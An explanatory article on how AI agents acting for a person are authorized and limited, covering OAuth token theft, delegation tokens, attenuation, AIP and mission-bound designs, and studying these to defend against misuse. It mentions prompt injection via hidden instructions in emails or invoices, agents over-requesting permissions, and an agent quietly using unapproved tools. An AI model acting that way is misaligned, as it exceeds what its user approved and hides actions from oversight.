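Long-lived tokens are valuable to thieves because they work without the user's password. In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chat tool owned by Salesloft, to copy data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. The stolen credentials included refresh tokens. Google's threat intelligence team dated the copying to 8–18 August and later estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attackers searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens.

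In a similar case in April 2022, GitHub reported that someone had stolen OAuth tokens issued to two developer services, Heroku and Travis CI, and used them to download private code from dozens of organisations. In both cases, customers had connected a tool to their accounts, and the thief took the tokens from the tool's provider. A company that runs agents for thousands of firms like Ana's would be the same kind of target.

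Short-lived access tokens don't solve this, because a thief with a refresh token may be able to get new ones. The IETF's *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, guidance from the body that publishes the OAuth standards, warns that a refresh token represents all the access granted to the client, which here is the agent. The main defences it describes are tying the token to a key that the agent holds and *rotation*. With rotation, the server issues a new refresh token at every refresh and cancels the old one. If a thief and the agent both use the same token, one of them will present a cancelled copy. The server can't tell which one is the thief, so it revokes the active token and the agent has to get a new approval.

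Frequent refreshing helps rotation expose a theft sooner. If a thief used Ana's refresh token first, her agent would normally present the cancelled copy within five minutes, or within an hour if its access tokens lasted an hour. But rotation doesn't catch a thief who takes a token from an agent that nobody runs any more, because that agent never presents the cancelled copy. The IETF also recommends that unused refresh tokens expire, but the thief's refreshes would count as use. An end date on the grant would stop the thief even if nobody had noticed the theft.

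Rotation can also cause false alarms. If the server sends a new refresh token but the connection fails before it arrives, the agent will retry with the old one, which looks like theft. If this happened once in every 10,000 refreshes, Ana's agent would lose its access two or three times in the quarter. Kumar's draft lets the agent recover the lost reply with a secret it created before the first attempt, and recommends a limit of 300 seconds.

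The IETF guidance also lets servers revoke refresh tokens when the user changes a password or logs out. Revoking after a password change makes sense, since the user may suspect a break-in, but doing so at logout would defeat the purpose of standing consent, because Ana's agent would stop working whenever she logged out.

### Asking the person again

None of the agent's 25,920 renewals involves Ana. Each one shows that the grant still exists and that someone holds a valid refresh token. The renewals would continue even if she had changed her mind, sold the firm or forgotten about the agent. In the draft, Watson likewise writes that refresh tokens neither grant authorization nor renew it.

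Open banking, which lets customers share bank data with other companies' apps, has tried two ways of checking back with customers. Under the EU's original rules, customers generally had to prove their identity to the bank again every 90 days if they wanted an app to keep reading their accounts. The EU lengthened the interval to 180 days in 2023. In 2022, the UK replaced the repeated bank login with a requirement that apps ask customers every 90 days whether they still consented, and stop collecting data if they didn't confirm.

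A bank login is good evidence that the right person is present, but someone can log in without thinking about whether they still want the app. The UK's question is more direct, but the company asking it wants the customer to say yes. Customers may also answer reflexively, as Yan's participants showed when they approved most of the overreaching actions put to them. The most valuable part of the UK rule is probably that access ends if the customer doesn't reply, so forgotten permissions don't last forever.

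Users should also be able to withdraw permission easily between these checks. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. That rule covers consent to the use of personal data, so it may not apply to everything Ana's agent does, but it is a good standard for agents generally. Ana approved the agent with one click on a screen that appeared automatically, so the accounting service would not meet this standard if she had to search through its settings to stop the agent.

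Ana's grant ends after 90 days, so a 90-day check would come just as it expired. If she wants the agent to continue into April, the authorization server could show her what the agent did in the first quarter, such as the number of adjustments, their total value and any that she reversed. The renewal request should come from the authorization server because the agent's summary goes only to her accountant.

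## Naming the agent and limiting what it can pass on

Ana's accountant may want to know whether Ana or her agent posted a $480 adjustment. The accounting service can show this only if the agent's token identifies both Ana and the agent. The service also needs this information to apply the $500 limit to the agent while still letting Ana post a $4,000 adjustment herself.

### Acting as Ana or for Ana

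Suppose Ana lets the agent use her own token, for example by having it work in a browser where she has signed in. The service can't distinguish the agent's requests from hers, so its log would list adjustments the agent posted at 3 a.m. as Ana's. She also couldn't cut off the agent without signing herself out.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes *impersonation* from *delegation*. Under impersonation, the agent has Ana's rights, perhaps with limits on scope or time, and is indistinguishable from her to the service. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and presents itself to the service as acting for Ana.

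Their standard lets software exchange one token for another at the authorization server. The request includes a *subject token*, which represents Ana, and may include an *actor token*, which represents the agent. Without an actor token, delegation is impossible and the new token can only impersonate Ana. With both, the server can issue a token like this (the values are invented):

```
{
  "iss": "login.books.example",
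  "sub": "ana-4821",
  "aud": "api.books.example",
  "scope": "invoices.read adjustments.write",
  "exp": 1799056800,
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

The `sub` claim still identifies Ana, and `act` (short for actor) identifies the agent using her authority. The server's policy determines whether the new token includes `act`, so sending an actor token doesn't guarantee a delegation token. Ana's original token can also include a `may_act` claim, which identifies who is allowed to become the actor. The server can check this claim before making the exchange.

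### Which agent the name refers to

The sample token in the first section identified the agent under `client_id` instead. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends this arrangement, with the person in `sub`. Services must consider both the agent and the person when deciding whether to allow a request.

This works if the agent and the client are the same program. But an accounting app might contain several agents, and then `client_id` would only identify the app. Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed identifying the user, the app and the agent separately:

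1. The app sends Ana to the authorization server with a `requested_actor` parameter that identifies the agent.
2. The server checks that it recognises the agent. Its consent screen should show the app, the agent and the scopes.
3. If Ana accepts, the app exchanges the one-time code for an access token and includes the agent's own token as proof of its identity.
4. The server checks that this is the agent Ana approved, and puts its identifier in `act`.

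The draft makes the consent screen optional, even though it proposes explicit consent. Sweeney (2026) points out in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* that the draft also covers only the first agent, not any agents that agent later appoints. McGuinness (2026) adds in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent the actor across token types. A service that checks only `act` could therefore miss an agent that another server put in `client_id`.

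A name can also be too general. If a company runs agents for thousands of firms under one `client_id`, the name `invoice-agent` identifies the product but not Ana's copy of it. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes that such platforms give each agent its own identifier and never reassign it. A new agent with a reused identifier might inherit permissions that someone gave to the old one.

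Token Exchange is an established standard, but most of the newer proposals are at an early stage. Senarath and Dissanayaka's draft expired on 26 February 2026. IETF drafts lapse after six months unless someone updates them, so this doesn't mean the IETF rejected it. Kasselman and colleagues' draft, often called AIMS after the Agent Identity Management System it describes, has progressed further. The IETF's WIMSE working group, which deals with the identity of software that runs across several systems, has adopted it and replaced the original with a working group version. The group can still change the text, and adoption doesn't make it a standard. According to Sweeney, the OAuth working group also changed its charter in June 2026 to cover agents that act for users, and several dozen individual drafts now deal with part of the problem.

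### Separate tokens for the person, the agent and the permission

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a fuller way of recording a delegation. The person signs in to an OpenID provider, which is a service that confirms people's identities to other sites, and registers the agent there. The design then uses three tokens:

- **The user's ID token** describes the person. Websites already use this kind of token for everyday logins.
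- **The agent-ID token** describes the agent. It can contain just an identifier, or also details of the agent's abilities and limitations. In one example, a medical portal gives a text-only agent access to a patient's video assessment, which the agent can't process. If the token had listed this limitation, the portal could have asked a human to review the video.
- **The delegation token** gives the agent permission to act for the person. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by including their hashes (short fingerprints of data), and should state when it expires or where a service can check for revocation. It can also include scope limits, a summary of the agent's goal and an address for logging its actions.

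The person signs the delegation token, whereas in ordinary OAuth the authorization server signs the access token. Ana's signature would be better evidence that she agreed to the terms, because the server couldn't have produced it by itself. But she would need a signing key, and software that showed her exactly what she was signing.

South and colleagues also describe how to write the limits. They distinguish limits on tasks, such as drafting a financial report, from limits on resources, such as reading a particular folder. Plain language is convenient for both, but a model may interpret a phrase like "sensitive data" differently from the user. They therefore want structured rules to control resources, and use a language model only to help write the rules:

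1. The user writes that the agent may read and write the directories about "projectAlpha", but may not open the financial folders.
2. The model turns this into a formal policy that lists the projectAlpha resources and denies access to `financials2023`.
3. The user checks the policy, corrects it if necessary and approves it.

Ordinary software then enforces the policy. If someone tricks the agent with hidden instructions, it still can't open a folder that the policy blocks.

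South and colleagues argue for this design in the main text but report no experiments there. They leave open how reliably a language model translates the instructions, and acknowledge that users may miss subtle errors, especially in long policies. They also warn that instructions can become outdated as new resources appear, which is a particular problem for standing consent. A rule against `financials2023` might not block a `financials2024` folder that someone adds a year later, even though the user's original sentence clearly covers it.

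For subagents, they suggest that the first agent describe its limits in plain language and that the receiving agent reply with a structured version, such as read-only access to two columns of a dataset. The user or the first agent then approves this version. Because the receiving agent drafts its own limits, a misreading could give it extra access if the first agent approves the draft without carefully comparing it to what the user allowed.

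### Tying a token to a key

An ordinary access token is a *bearer token*, which means that the service accepts it from anyone who presents it. If a thief copies the token, the `act` claim doesn't help, because the service will think that the thief is Ana's agent. A key-bound token prevents this:

1. The agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and can share the public key.
2. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the agent's token.
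3. The agent sends a short signed message, called a *proof*, with each request. Only someone with the private key can produce the signature.
4. The service checks that the signature matches the fingerprint in the token, and rejects the proof if it is too old or someone has already used it.

A thief with only the token can't complete step 3. Sweeney uses a standard called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) for this. Kasselman and colleagues describe a similar proof that includes a hash of its credential, so nobody can pair it with a different one. The agent can also prove it has the key when it opens an encrypted connection to the service. This is harder if a proxy sits between them, because the proxy often ends the agent's connection and opens a new one to the service.

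The protection depends on where the agent keeps its private key. A company that stores keys and tokens in the same database could lose both in one theft. Kasselman and colleagues suggest keeping keys in secure hardware where possible. They also require that the language model have no access to credentials, because instructions hidden in an email could lead it to reveal them. But if such instructions cause the agent to post a false adjustment, a key-bound token won't stop it, because the agent will sign the request with the correct key.

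### Narrowing a token at the server

Suppose Ana's agent uses a subagent to read invoices. If the agent hands over its own token, the subagent can also post adjustments. The agent should instead *attenuate* its authority, which means narrowing a credential before passing it on, so that the receiver never has more authority than the giver.

With Token Exchange, the authorization server does the narrowing. The request contains the agent's token as the subject token and the subagent's token as the actor token, and asks only for `invoices.read`. The server can then issue a token for Ana with these two claims:

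```
"scope": "invoices.read",
"act": {
  "sub": "invoice-reader",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the subagent, which is the current actor, and the inner one identifies the agent that appointed it. Jones and colleagues describe the inner claims as "informational only", and services must ignore them when deciding on access. So if the accounting service distrusted the agent that appointed a subagent, it couldn't use the inner claims to refuse that subagent.

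Token Exchange also doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one, so whether it is narrower depends on each server's policy. Sweeney describes another weakness, *delegation chain splicing*, reported to the OAuth working group in February 2026. In this attack, a compromised program sends a subject token from one delegation with an actor token from another, and the server signs a record of a delegation that never happened.

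*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a separate record for each delegation. The record identifies the two agents, gives the time and can include the scope passed on, which must not be wider than the delegating agent's own. The authorization server signs every record. The draft recommends that the delegating agent sign too, so that a compromised server can't invent a delegation by itself.

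Under Token Exchange, cancelling the agent's token doesn't automatically cancel a token that the server issued in exchange for it, so the subagent might keep its access for a while after the agent has lost its own. In Sweeney's design, a central server keeps the real credentials and makes each call on the agents' behalf, so it can cut off every subagent at once. But because every request has to go through that server, an outage would stop all the agents.

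### Narrowing a token offline

The agent can also narrow some credentials without contacting any server, including *macaroons*, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014. Macaroons use HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a text to produce a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work out the key from the code.

Here is how the accounting service could give Ana's agent a macaroon that the agent then narrows for the subagent:

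1. The service has a secret key, K. It computes s₀ = HMAC(K, "Ana's grant").
2. It adds her end date by computing s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "before 1 April 2027"). It gives the agent both lines of text and s₁, but keeps s₀ to itself.
3. The agent adds a restriction by computing s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read only"). It gives the subagent all three lines and s₂, but keeps s₁.
4. The subagent sends the three lines and s₂ with its request.
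5. The service starts from K, repeats the calculation and checks that it also gets s₂. It then checks that the date is before 1 April and that the request only reads data.

The subagent would need s₁ to remove "read only", and it can't work out s₁ from s₂. The subagent could add another line, such as the name of one supplier, and pass the result to a third agent. A request has to satisfy every line, so adding one can never increase access.

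A service needs K to check a macaroon, and anyone with K can create new ones. This is fine for Ana's accounting service, which would check only its own macaroons. But if her bank had to accept them too, it would need K and could forge permissions for the accounting service. *Biscuit* tokens avoid this by using public-key signatures, which anyone can check without being able to forge them.

Offline narrowing is quick and works even when the authorization server is down. But the server has no record of the subagent, so it can't block the delegation or show it to Ana.

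### The Agent Identity Protocol

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) builds a full system for agents on Biscuit tokens. Each token is a series of signed blocks. The person's system signs the first block, which sets the allowed tools, a spending limit, an expiry time and a maximum delegation depth. Each agent that delegates adds a block that identifies the receiver and can only reduce these permissions. The agent must also give its reason for delegating in a context field. The last agent can add a final block that records the result and the cost.

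The protocol's cryptography adds too little delay to be an obstacle. A token with five delegations was about 2.2 to 2.4 kilobytes and took less than a millisecond to check. In ten runs with two agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, the protocol added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to tasks that took about 2.7 seconds. All these tests ran on one computer, so the results leave out ordinary network delays.

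Prakash also tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, such as using a tool outside the scope or presenting an expired token. AIP rejected all 600 attempts, while ordinary signed tokens rejected four of the six kinds. This is a useful test of whether the software follows its own rules, but it is weak evidence about security in general. The two attacks that only AIP rejected were exceeding the maximum depth and leaving the context field empty, which break rules that ordinary signed tokens don't have. A dishonest agent could get around the second rule by writing "work" in the field. Prakash says that AIP doesn't prevent agents from misusing tools they are allowed to use, and lists a comparison with a real OAuth 2.1 system as future work.

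A bigger limitation for standing consent is that AIP relies on tokens that last less than an hour, and its current software doesn't enforce revocation checks. Ana's system would have to keep signing new first blocks all quarter and would need a separate record of her consent showing when to stop.

### A subagent that can read but not post

In simplified form, an AIP token for Ana's subagent might look like this:

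```
Block 0, signed by Ana's system
  tools: invoices.read, adjustments.write
  maximum depth: 1
  expires: 10:00

Block 1, signed by invoice-agent
  delegate: invoice-reader
  tools: invoices.read
  context: "extract totals from March invoices"
  expires: 09:15
```

The maximum depth is the number of delegation blocks the token can have. With a limit of one, Ana's agent can appoint subagents, but they can't appoint any of their own.

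| Attempt at 09:05 | Result |
|---|---|
| The subagent reads an invoice | Allowed |
| The subagent posts a $40 adjustment | Refused, because Block 1 doesn't include posting |
| The subagent adds a block that includes posting | Refused, because a block can't add permissions |
| The subagent appoints another subagent | Refused, because the depth would be two |
| Ana's agent appoints 200 more subagents | Allowed |

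The last attempt succeeds because each new subagent gets its own copy of Block 0 with a different Block 1. Every copy has a depth of one, and AIP's rules don't limit the number of copies. If each agent appoints *b* subagents and the maximum depth is *d*, the total is *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ. With AIP's default depth of three and ten subagents each, the total is 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 subagents.

None of Ana's 201 subagents can post anything, but they can still cause harm. Each one may hold a copy of her suppliers' data, and each could follow instructions hidden in an invoice. Limits on individual tokens also don't cap the total. AIP's spending limit applies to each token separately, so an agent with a $5 limit could give ten subagents $5 each, and together they could spend $50.

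Limiting the number of subagents requires a system that counts them. An authorization server that issues every subagent's token could refuse requests beyond the limit. With offline narrowing, the accounting service can detect a subagent only when that subagent makes a request, so it would have to keep a record of previous subagents, as with other limits that depend on past actions.

### Agents the person never saw

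Ana approved `invoice-agent` and has never heard of `invoice-reader`. It is reasonable to think her consent covers the subagent anyway, because it can do only what she has already allowed. People accept similar arrangements with human professionals. For example, a client of an accounting firm doesn't usually approve each employee who works on the books.

But Ana may have chosen the agent because she trusts the company that runs it. A subagent might belong to another company, with weaker security or different rules about keeping data. Attenuation limits what the subagent can do on the accounting service, but it doesn't make the subagent's operator trustworthy.

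Liu and colleagues let the authorization server prompt the user before an agent delegates to a new agent for the first time, before a high-risk operation, or when the new agent belongs to a different *trust domain* (roughly, a different organisation's systems). The server can skip the prompt if a standing authorization already covers the delegation. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide whether Ana's standing consent covers subagents, and the consent screens described so far don't include that question.

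In a similar situation, the GDPR requires a company that processes personal data for another company to get written permission before it brings in a subcontractor. The permission can be general, but then the company must announce each new subcontractor in advance so that its client can object. For Ana, the authorization server could send these notices, but only if it issued the subagents' tokens or the agent had to report each subagent it appointed. If her agent started dozens of short-lived subagents a day, she would soon ignore the notices, so it would make more sense to announce new companies than individual subagents.

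A reasonable default would be for Ana's consent to cover subagents that the same company runs with narrower permissions, and for the authorization server to ask her before another company gets access. The consent screen could state this limit as, for example, "This agent may use up to five helpers from the same company." The server could enforce the number if it issued every subagent's token. To enforce the same-company limit, it would also need a reliable record of which company runs each agent.

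## Tying every token to a task the person approved

Suppose Ana's agent also reads her bank payments and her mailbox, so it holds grants from three companies. On 20 February her accountant takes over the reconciliation, and Ana withdraws the agent's permission at the accounting service. The bank and the mail provider keep issuing tokens because nothing in their grants links them to the reconciliation. McGuinness describes the general problem that nothing checks whether the agent is still pursuing the task the person approved, even when each token is valid and each request is within its scope.

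Such a check would have to establish whether the person's approval still stands, and whether the agent is working on that task or using the same permissions for something else, such as comparing suppliers' prices for another customer. OAuth's existing records are little help because a grant lists what Ana allowed but not what it was for, and a refresh token only extends the access.

Two proposals from 2026 store the approved task as a *mission* that later tokens refer to. McGuinness's Mission-Bound Authorization draft extends OAuth and mainly checks that the approval is still valid. Dick Hardt's AAuth is a new protocol that is also meant to assess whether the agent is still working on the approved task.

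### From a task to a list of permissions

In McGuinness's invoice example, an agent has to reconcile the invoices for the third quarter of 2026 and post adjustments under $500. It sends the authorization server a proposal, called a *mission intent*, directly and not through the user's browser, where someone could tamper with it. The proposal contains these parts:

| Part | In the invoice example | What the server does with it |
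|---|---|---|
| `goal` | Reconcile the quarter's invoices and post small adjustments | Shows it to the person and uses it to work out permissions |
| `resources` | One accounting server | Gives no permissions for any other server |
| `constraints` | Two sentences about dates and amounts | Uses them to work out permissions |
| `success_criteria` | Every invoice reconciled, every adjustment linked to an invoice | Shows and records them |
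| `purpose` | A label for reconciliation | Records it |
| `expires_at` | 31 December 2026 | Issues no tokens after this date |
| `controls` | Login with more than one factor, and at most 200 rounds of issuing tokens | Enforces both |

The server then translates the proposal into structured permissions. In the example, it produces one entry for reading invoices issued from July to September and another for writing journal entries of up to $500. Both use the `authorization_details` format, which leaves each service to define amounts and dates. McGuinness adds a few limits with fixed names and meanings, including a maximum amount, an earliest and latest date of issue, and the internet domain of a recipient. Each limit has a rule for deciding which of two values is narrower, so servers no longer need to invent their own.

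The translation isn't standardised, so two authorization servers may produce different permissions from the same proposal. McGuinness considers this a matter of local policy. An agent can reduce the uncertainty by including the exact permissions it is requesting. The server may then narrow these but not broaden them, and the same proposal under the same version of the server's policy must produce the same result. A server may also generate permissions from the text, perhaps with a language model, but then it can't guarantee the same result twice. McGuinness prefers narrowing when different companies' systems have to agree. However, narrowing lets the agent write the first version of its own permissions, and agents tend to request more than they need.

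Even the draft's own example translates the goal inexactly. The goal limits adjustments to *under* $500, but the derived ceiling of 500.00 allows one of exactly $500. The error is one cent here, but a model translating "small corrections" could be off by much more. The article *Open world OAuth still needs mission shaping* argues that this translation remains difficult even after agents and unfamiliar services can connect safely.

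The permissions can differ from the goal, so the server must show the person both. If she accepts, the server stores a mission with the proposal, the permissions, the names of the agent and the approver, the policy version and the end date. After that, only the mission's state can change, for example from active to revoked.

### What the hashes prove

A hash, or fingerprint, is easy to recompute from the data it covers, but in practice nobody can find different data with the same one. McGuinness's server computes two for each mission. The `intent_hash` covers the proposed task, and the `authority_hash` covers the permissions. The calculation is the same for both:

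1. The server combines the data with its own address and a label for the kind of data, so that nobody can pass off a task's fingerprint as that of a permission list or reuse it at another server.
2. It writes the result in a standard form, with the field names sorted and no extra spaces. Otherwise a stray space would change the fingerprint.
3. It applies SHA-256, a standard hash function, and encodes the output as text.

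For a shortened version of the invoice task, the `intent_hash` begins `6mIFoCz79uCH`. If someone changed "Q3" to "Q4" in the stored goal, the new hash would be completely different.

Suppose that in May, Ana and the accounting company disagree about whether she approved a limit of $500 or $5,000. An auditor can recompute the `authority_hash` from the stored permissions and compare it with the one in a token from January. If someone at the company had since raised the stored limit, the hashes wouldn't match. The check works only if somebody kept the token or its hash. McGuinness recommends that services log the mission and token identifiers, so a service that wants this evidence would also have to log the hash.

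The `intent_hash` is weaker evidence against the company that runs the server, because tokens aren't required to include it. An insider could rewrite the task description and its hash together, and nobody would notice unless another party had kept a copy.

Neither hash shows that Ana understood what she approved, that her screen displayed it faithfully, or that the permissions suited the task. The accounting service also can't use the `authority_hash` as a quick check on every token, because the hash covers the whole approved list and a token may contain only part of it, such as when the agent asks for read-only access. The service enforces the permissions in the token, and the hash is mostly useful for later audits.

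### Issuing a token under a mission

Each time the agent asks for a token, the authorization server in McGuinness's design goes through these checks:

1. It finds the mission from the agent's one-time code, refresh token or existing access token. If the agent just supplies a mission's identifier, that gives it no authority.
2. It refuses the request if the mission isn't active.
3. It refuses if the request would exceed the maximum number of times the server may issue tokens.
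4. It checks that the new token's permissions are within the approved ones.
5. It issues a token that expires no later than the mission. The token has a `mission` claim containing the mission's identifier, the address of the server that approved it and the `authority_hash`.

The comparison in step 4 is called the *subset rule*. Each permission in the new token must fit inside an approved one, and limits can be added or tightened but never dropped. If Ana has approved adjustments of up to $500, the rule gives these results:

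| Permission the agent requests | Result |
|---|---|
| Post adjustments up to $300 | Allowed |
| Post adjustments up to $500, in one company's books only | Allowed, because it adds a limit |
| Post adjustments, with no amount stated | Refused, because a missing limit counts as unlimited |
| Post adjustments up to €400 | Refused, because the rule doesn't convert currencies |
| Delete adjustments | Refused |

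The maximum in step 3 is harder to set for a standing consent. Every refresh and every token exchange for a subagent counts towards it. Tokens in the invoice example last five minutes, so 200 of them would cover only 16 hours and 40 minutes of continuous work, but that mission runs for 11 weeks. If Ana's agent worked for an hour a day, it would need 1,080 tokens in the quarter. A maximum near that number would at least stop it from running around the clock for a week.

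Once Ana ends the mission, the server stops issuing tokens for it, and the existing ones expire within minutes. This fixes the problem with her bank and mail provider only if they take part. The core draft covers one authorization server, and a companion draft describes how another organisation's server can honour the mission.

If a service also accepts ordinary tokens, the agent could get one outside the mission with the same permissions, and that token would keep working after the mission ended. McGuinness therefore lets services reject any token without a `mission` claim.

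### Who enforces each limit

McGuinness lists who is responsible for each kind of limit, and what happens if that party doesn't enforce it:

| Limit | Enforced by | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Which server the agent may use, and for which actions | A resource server that reads structured permissions | A server that reads only scopes enforces the broad label |
| Amounts, dates and similar constraints | A resource server that understands the constraint | A mission-aware server must refuse the request, but a scope-only server ignores the constraint |
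| How many times the server may issue tokens | The authorization server | It always applies there, but doesn't count tokens that another organisation's server issues |

The row on constraints matters most to Ana. If her accounting service reads only scopes, the agent can still post a $4,000 adjustment, even though the mission records a $500 limit and the hash proves she approved it. McGuinness recommends telling the person which limits a particular system actually enforces. For Ana, that might mean a notice on the consent screen that the $500 limit has no effect.

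The table omits some parts of the proposal because no party enforces them. The success criteria and the purpose label can't affect the agent's permissions, though whether a purpose label could ever do more is disputed. The design also doesn't check whether a particular adjustment serves the task. McGuinness leaves that check to an optional layer that would examine each important action as it happens, and leaves limits on running totals to an experimental add-on.

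He also advises against broad standing missions and prefers a separate one for each concrete task, which limits the damage if someone takes over the agent. The design therefore supports long-lasting consent better than consent that covers many kinds of work. Ana's reconciliation is concrete enough for one mission, even though it lasts three months, but someone who wanted an agent to "handle my paperwork this year" would have to approve a separate mission for each job.

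### A mission in plain language

In AAuth, the person chooses her own person server, which keeps her missions and answers agents' requests for access. In Hardt's example, an agent proposes to plan and book a trip to Japan next month for two adults, on a budget of about $5,000, and to show them an itinerary before it books anything. The proposal, written in Markdown, also lists the tools the agent requests (web search, flight booking and hotel booking) and two booking sites.

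The person can question the agent through the person server and change the description before approving it. In the example, the person approves the web search and reading tools, so the agent is supposed to ask again before using the booking tools.

The person server then hashes the exact text of the approved mission and uses the hash as the mission's identifier. If the identifier were an ordinary number, the server could later attach it to a different text. Tokens under an AAuth mission carry a hash of the task description, rather than a hash of the permissions as McGuinness's tokens do. The agent also receives the full text, so the person server isn't the only party with a copy.

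To use the flight site, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It asks the person server for a *person token* for that site and names the mission. The token identifies the person but grants no permissions.
2. It presents the token to the site, which returns a signed statement of the access that the agent needs.
3. It sends this statement to the person server, usually with a written reason.
4. The person server compares the request with the mission and with what the agent has done so far. It can approve, refuse or ask the person.
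5. If it approves, the agent receives an access token that lasts at most an hour. The site can also have its own server apply further rules and issue the token.

The site's signature in step 2 prevents the agent from understating the access it wants. Step 4 is for decisions that fixed rules handle badly, such as whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. Either the person or software can make these decisions, and Hardt expects AI systems to take over more of them as they improve.

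AAuth has no refresh tokens, so the agent repeats steps 2 to 5 whenever its access expires. If Ana's agent ran all quarter, the person server would compare its work with the mission at least 2,160 times. Ordinary OAuth refreshes involve no such comparison. If the person server wrongly refused one request in every 1,000, the agent would be interrupted about twice. But the person server checks only requests for access, not each action, so an agent with an hour's access to a booking site can make several bookings without another check.

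### The log and its updates

The person server keeps a log of the agent's requests, its reasons, the decisions and any questions the person asked. When the hotel in the Japan itinerary is full, the agent records an *update* that proposes a similar hotel two blocks away. The person server can accept the update itself or ask the person first.

An accepted update leaves the original text and its hash unchanged, so the agent's tokens keep working. The update gets its own hash and is added to the log. Hardt defines the mission from then on as the original text plus all accepted updates, and an auditor has to read both.

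The agent can therefore adapt without starting again, but a series of reasonable updates could take it far from what the person approved. It might change the hotel, then the city, then the dates. Under Hardt's rule, the agent needs a new mission once the original description no longer fits the work, but software that compares each update only with the previous one might not detect when that happens.

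The mission ends when the person accepts the agent's final report, which in the example lists flights and a hotel for 7–14 May at a total of $4,180. Even if the person never accepted the report, the mission would expire on 7 May, so if the hotel cancelled the booking on 10 May, the agent would need a new mission to find another hotel.

### Approved lists that don't bind the agent

AAuth does not enforce the list of approved tools. The agent runs its tools on its own side, where no other party in the protocol can see them. Hardt describes the list as a record of what the person agreed to. The agent is supposed to ask the person server before using a tool that isn't on the list, and can report what it has done afterwards. If it uses an unapproved tool and doesn't report it, the log won't include that use.

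Hardt concludes that a person's real influence over these tools comes from choosing the company that provides the agent, because that company builds the software that controls which tools run. So a tool list can't stop Ana's agent from copying her suppliers' data into a file on its own computer.

During the mission, the agent may also ask for access to websites and services outside the approved list, and the log will show these requests. The person server can refuse them, but it can't block tools that run on the agent's side.

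The person server also isn't involved in every kind of access. AAuth lets a service recognise the agent directly, or run its own login and consent screen. If Ana's accounting service did either, the agent could work there without the person server comparing anything with her mission.

### An invoice from December

On the night of 12 January, Ana's agent finds a $1,900 payment that doesn't match any invoice from this quarter. The payment settles an invoice dated 18 December, which her first condition doesn't let the agent read. Nobody thought of this when she set up the agent, although January payments often settle December bills.

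Under McGuinness's design, the accounting service won't return the invoice because it is older than the earliest permitted date. If the agent asks the authorization server for a token with an earlier date, the subset rule blocks the request. The agent has to propose a wider mission for Ana to approve in the morning. It can continue with the other invoices until then, and the new mission will record exactly what she added. But she has to approve a whole mission for one invoice, and the agent may well ask for all of December to avoid bothering her again.

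Under Hardt's design, whether the agent can open the December invoice depends on how the accounting service defines its scopes, because the permissions in AAuth's tokens are scopes. If the service has one scope for reading invoices, the agent can open the December invoice with its current token without asking anyone, and Ana's sentence about this quarter's invoices has no effect.

If the service treats older invoices separately, it will ask for a new token and the request will reach the person server. The person server might ask Ana, or it might decide that one December invoice is clearly part of reconciling January's payments. The agent could then finish the job at 2 a.m., and the log would record why it got access.

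This second outcome is the best one for Ana if the judgement is right. But the agent writes the reason, and hidden instructions in a supplier's email could lead it to write a convincing one. Hardt forbids the person server from relying only on the agent's words when the service has described the same access, but the service's description shows which invoice the agent wants, not why it wants it. The closest evidence on how well software would judge such requests is the experiment by El Helou and colleagues, in which permissions were matched to tasks less reliably as the tasks needed more permissions.

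Ana would do best with parts of both designs. The accounting service could enforce the date limit, and the person server could decide whether to wake her about an exception.

### Extending OAuth or starting again

The main argument for extending OAuth is that services already use it. McGuinness's draft builds on existing standards for structured permissions and signed tokens, and a service can check those tokens without contacting the authorization server. Even a service that understands only scopes can accept them, but it would not enforce Ana's $500 limit.

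Hardt also objects to relying on structured permissions across many companies, because each pair of client and server has to agree on what the fields mean. That is manageable for one service but not for thousands. He points to User-Managed Access, an earlier system for sharing data between organisations, whose adoption stalled because the parties couldn't agree on what permissions meant. McGuinness partly addresses this by fixing the names of common limits. Amounts and dates mean much the same everywhere, and they are the limits Ana most needs a service to enforce.

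Hardt argues that agents need a new protocol because they break OAuth's assumptions. OAuth clients traditionally register with each authorization server and get a different identifier from each, but agents often discover services while they work. He cites the Model Context Protocol, which adopted OAuth and then needed a way for agents to register automatically at every server. Ordinary OAuth tokens also work for anyone who steals them, and OAuth has no missions or logs.

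OAuth extensions exist for each of these problems. Key-bound tokens deal with theft. A client can publish its description at a web address and use that address as its identifier everywhere, which the Model Context Protocol has recommended since November 2025. McGuinness's draft shows that OAuth can support missions too. Hardt argues that a pile of extensions lacks the coherence of a protocol designed for agents from the start.

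A new protocol is also slower to reach the services people use. To speed adoption, AAuth lets a service start small, for example by wrapping its existing OAuth tokens. But services that stop there don't involve the person server, so Ana would get little benefit from her mission until the accounting company did more work. Either design requires work from the company, which must enforce structured limits for McGuinness's or produce signed descriptions of access for Hardt's.

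McGuinness doesn't treat OAuth as the settled choice for missions. In *AAuth now has a mission layer*, he calls AAuth a better base than OAuth for anyone starting from nothing, and withdraws his earlier objection that AAuth had no clear place for a mission. He ends his four-part series *Mission-Bound OAuth* by questioning whether missions belong in OAuth at all.

### Where the proposals stand

As of December 2026, neither design is a standard. McGuinness builds on published standards, including structured permissions and Token Exchange, but his mission draft is an individual proposal. The version of 6 July 2026 expires on 7 January 2027 unless he updates it.

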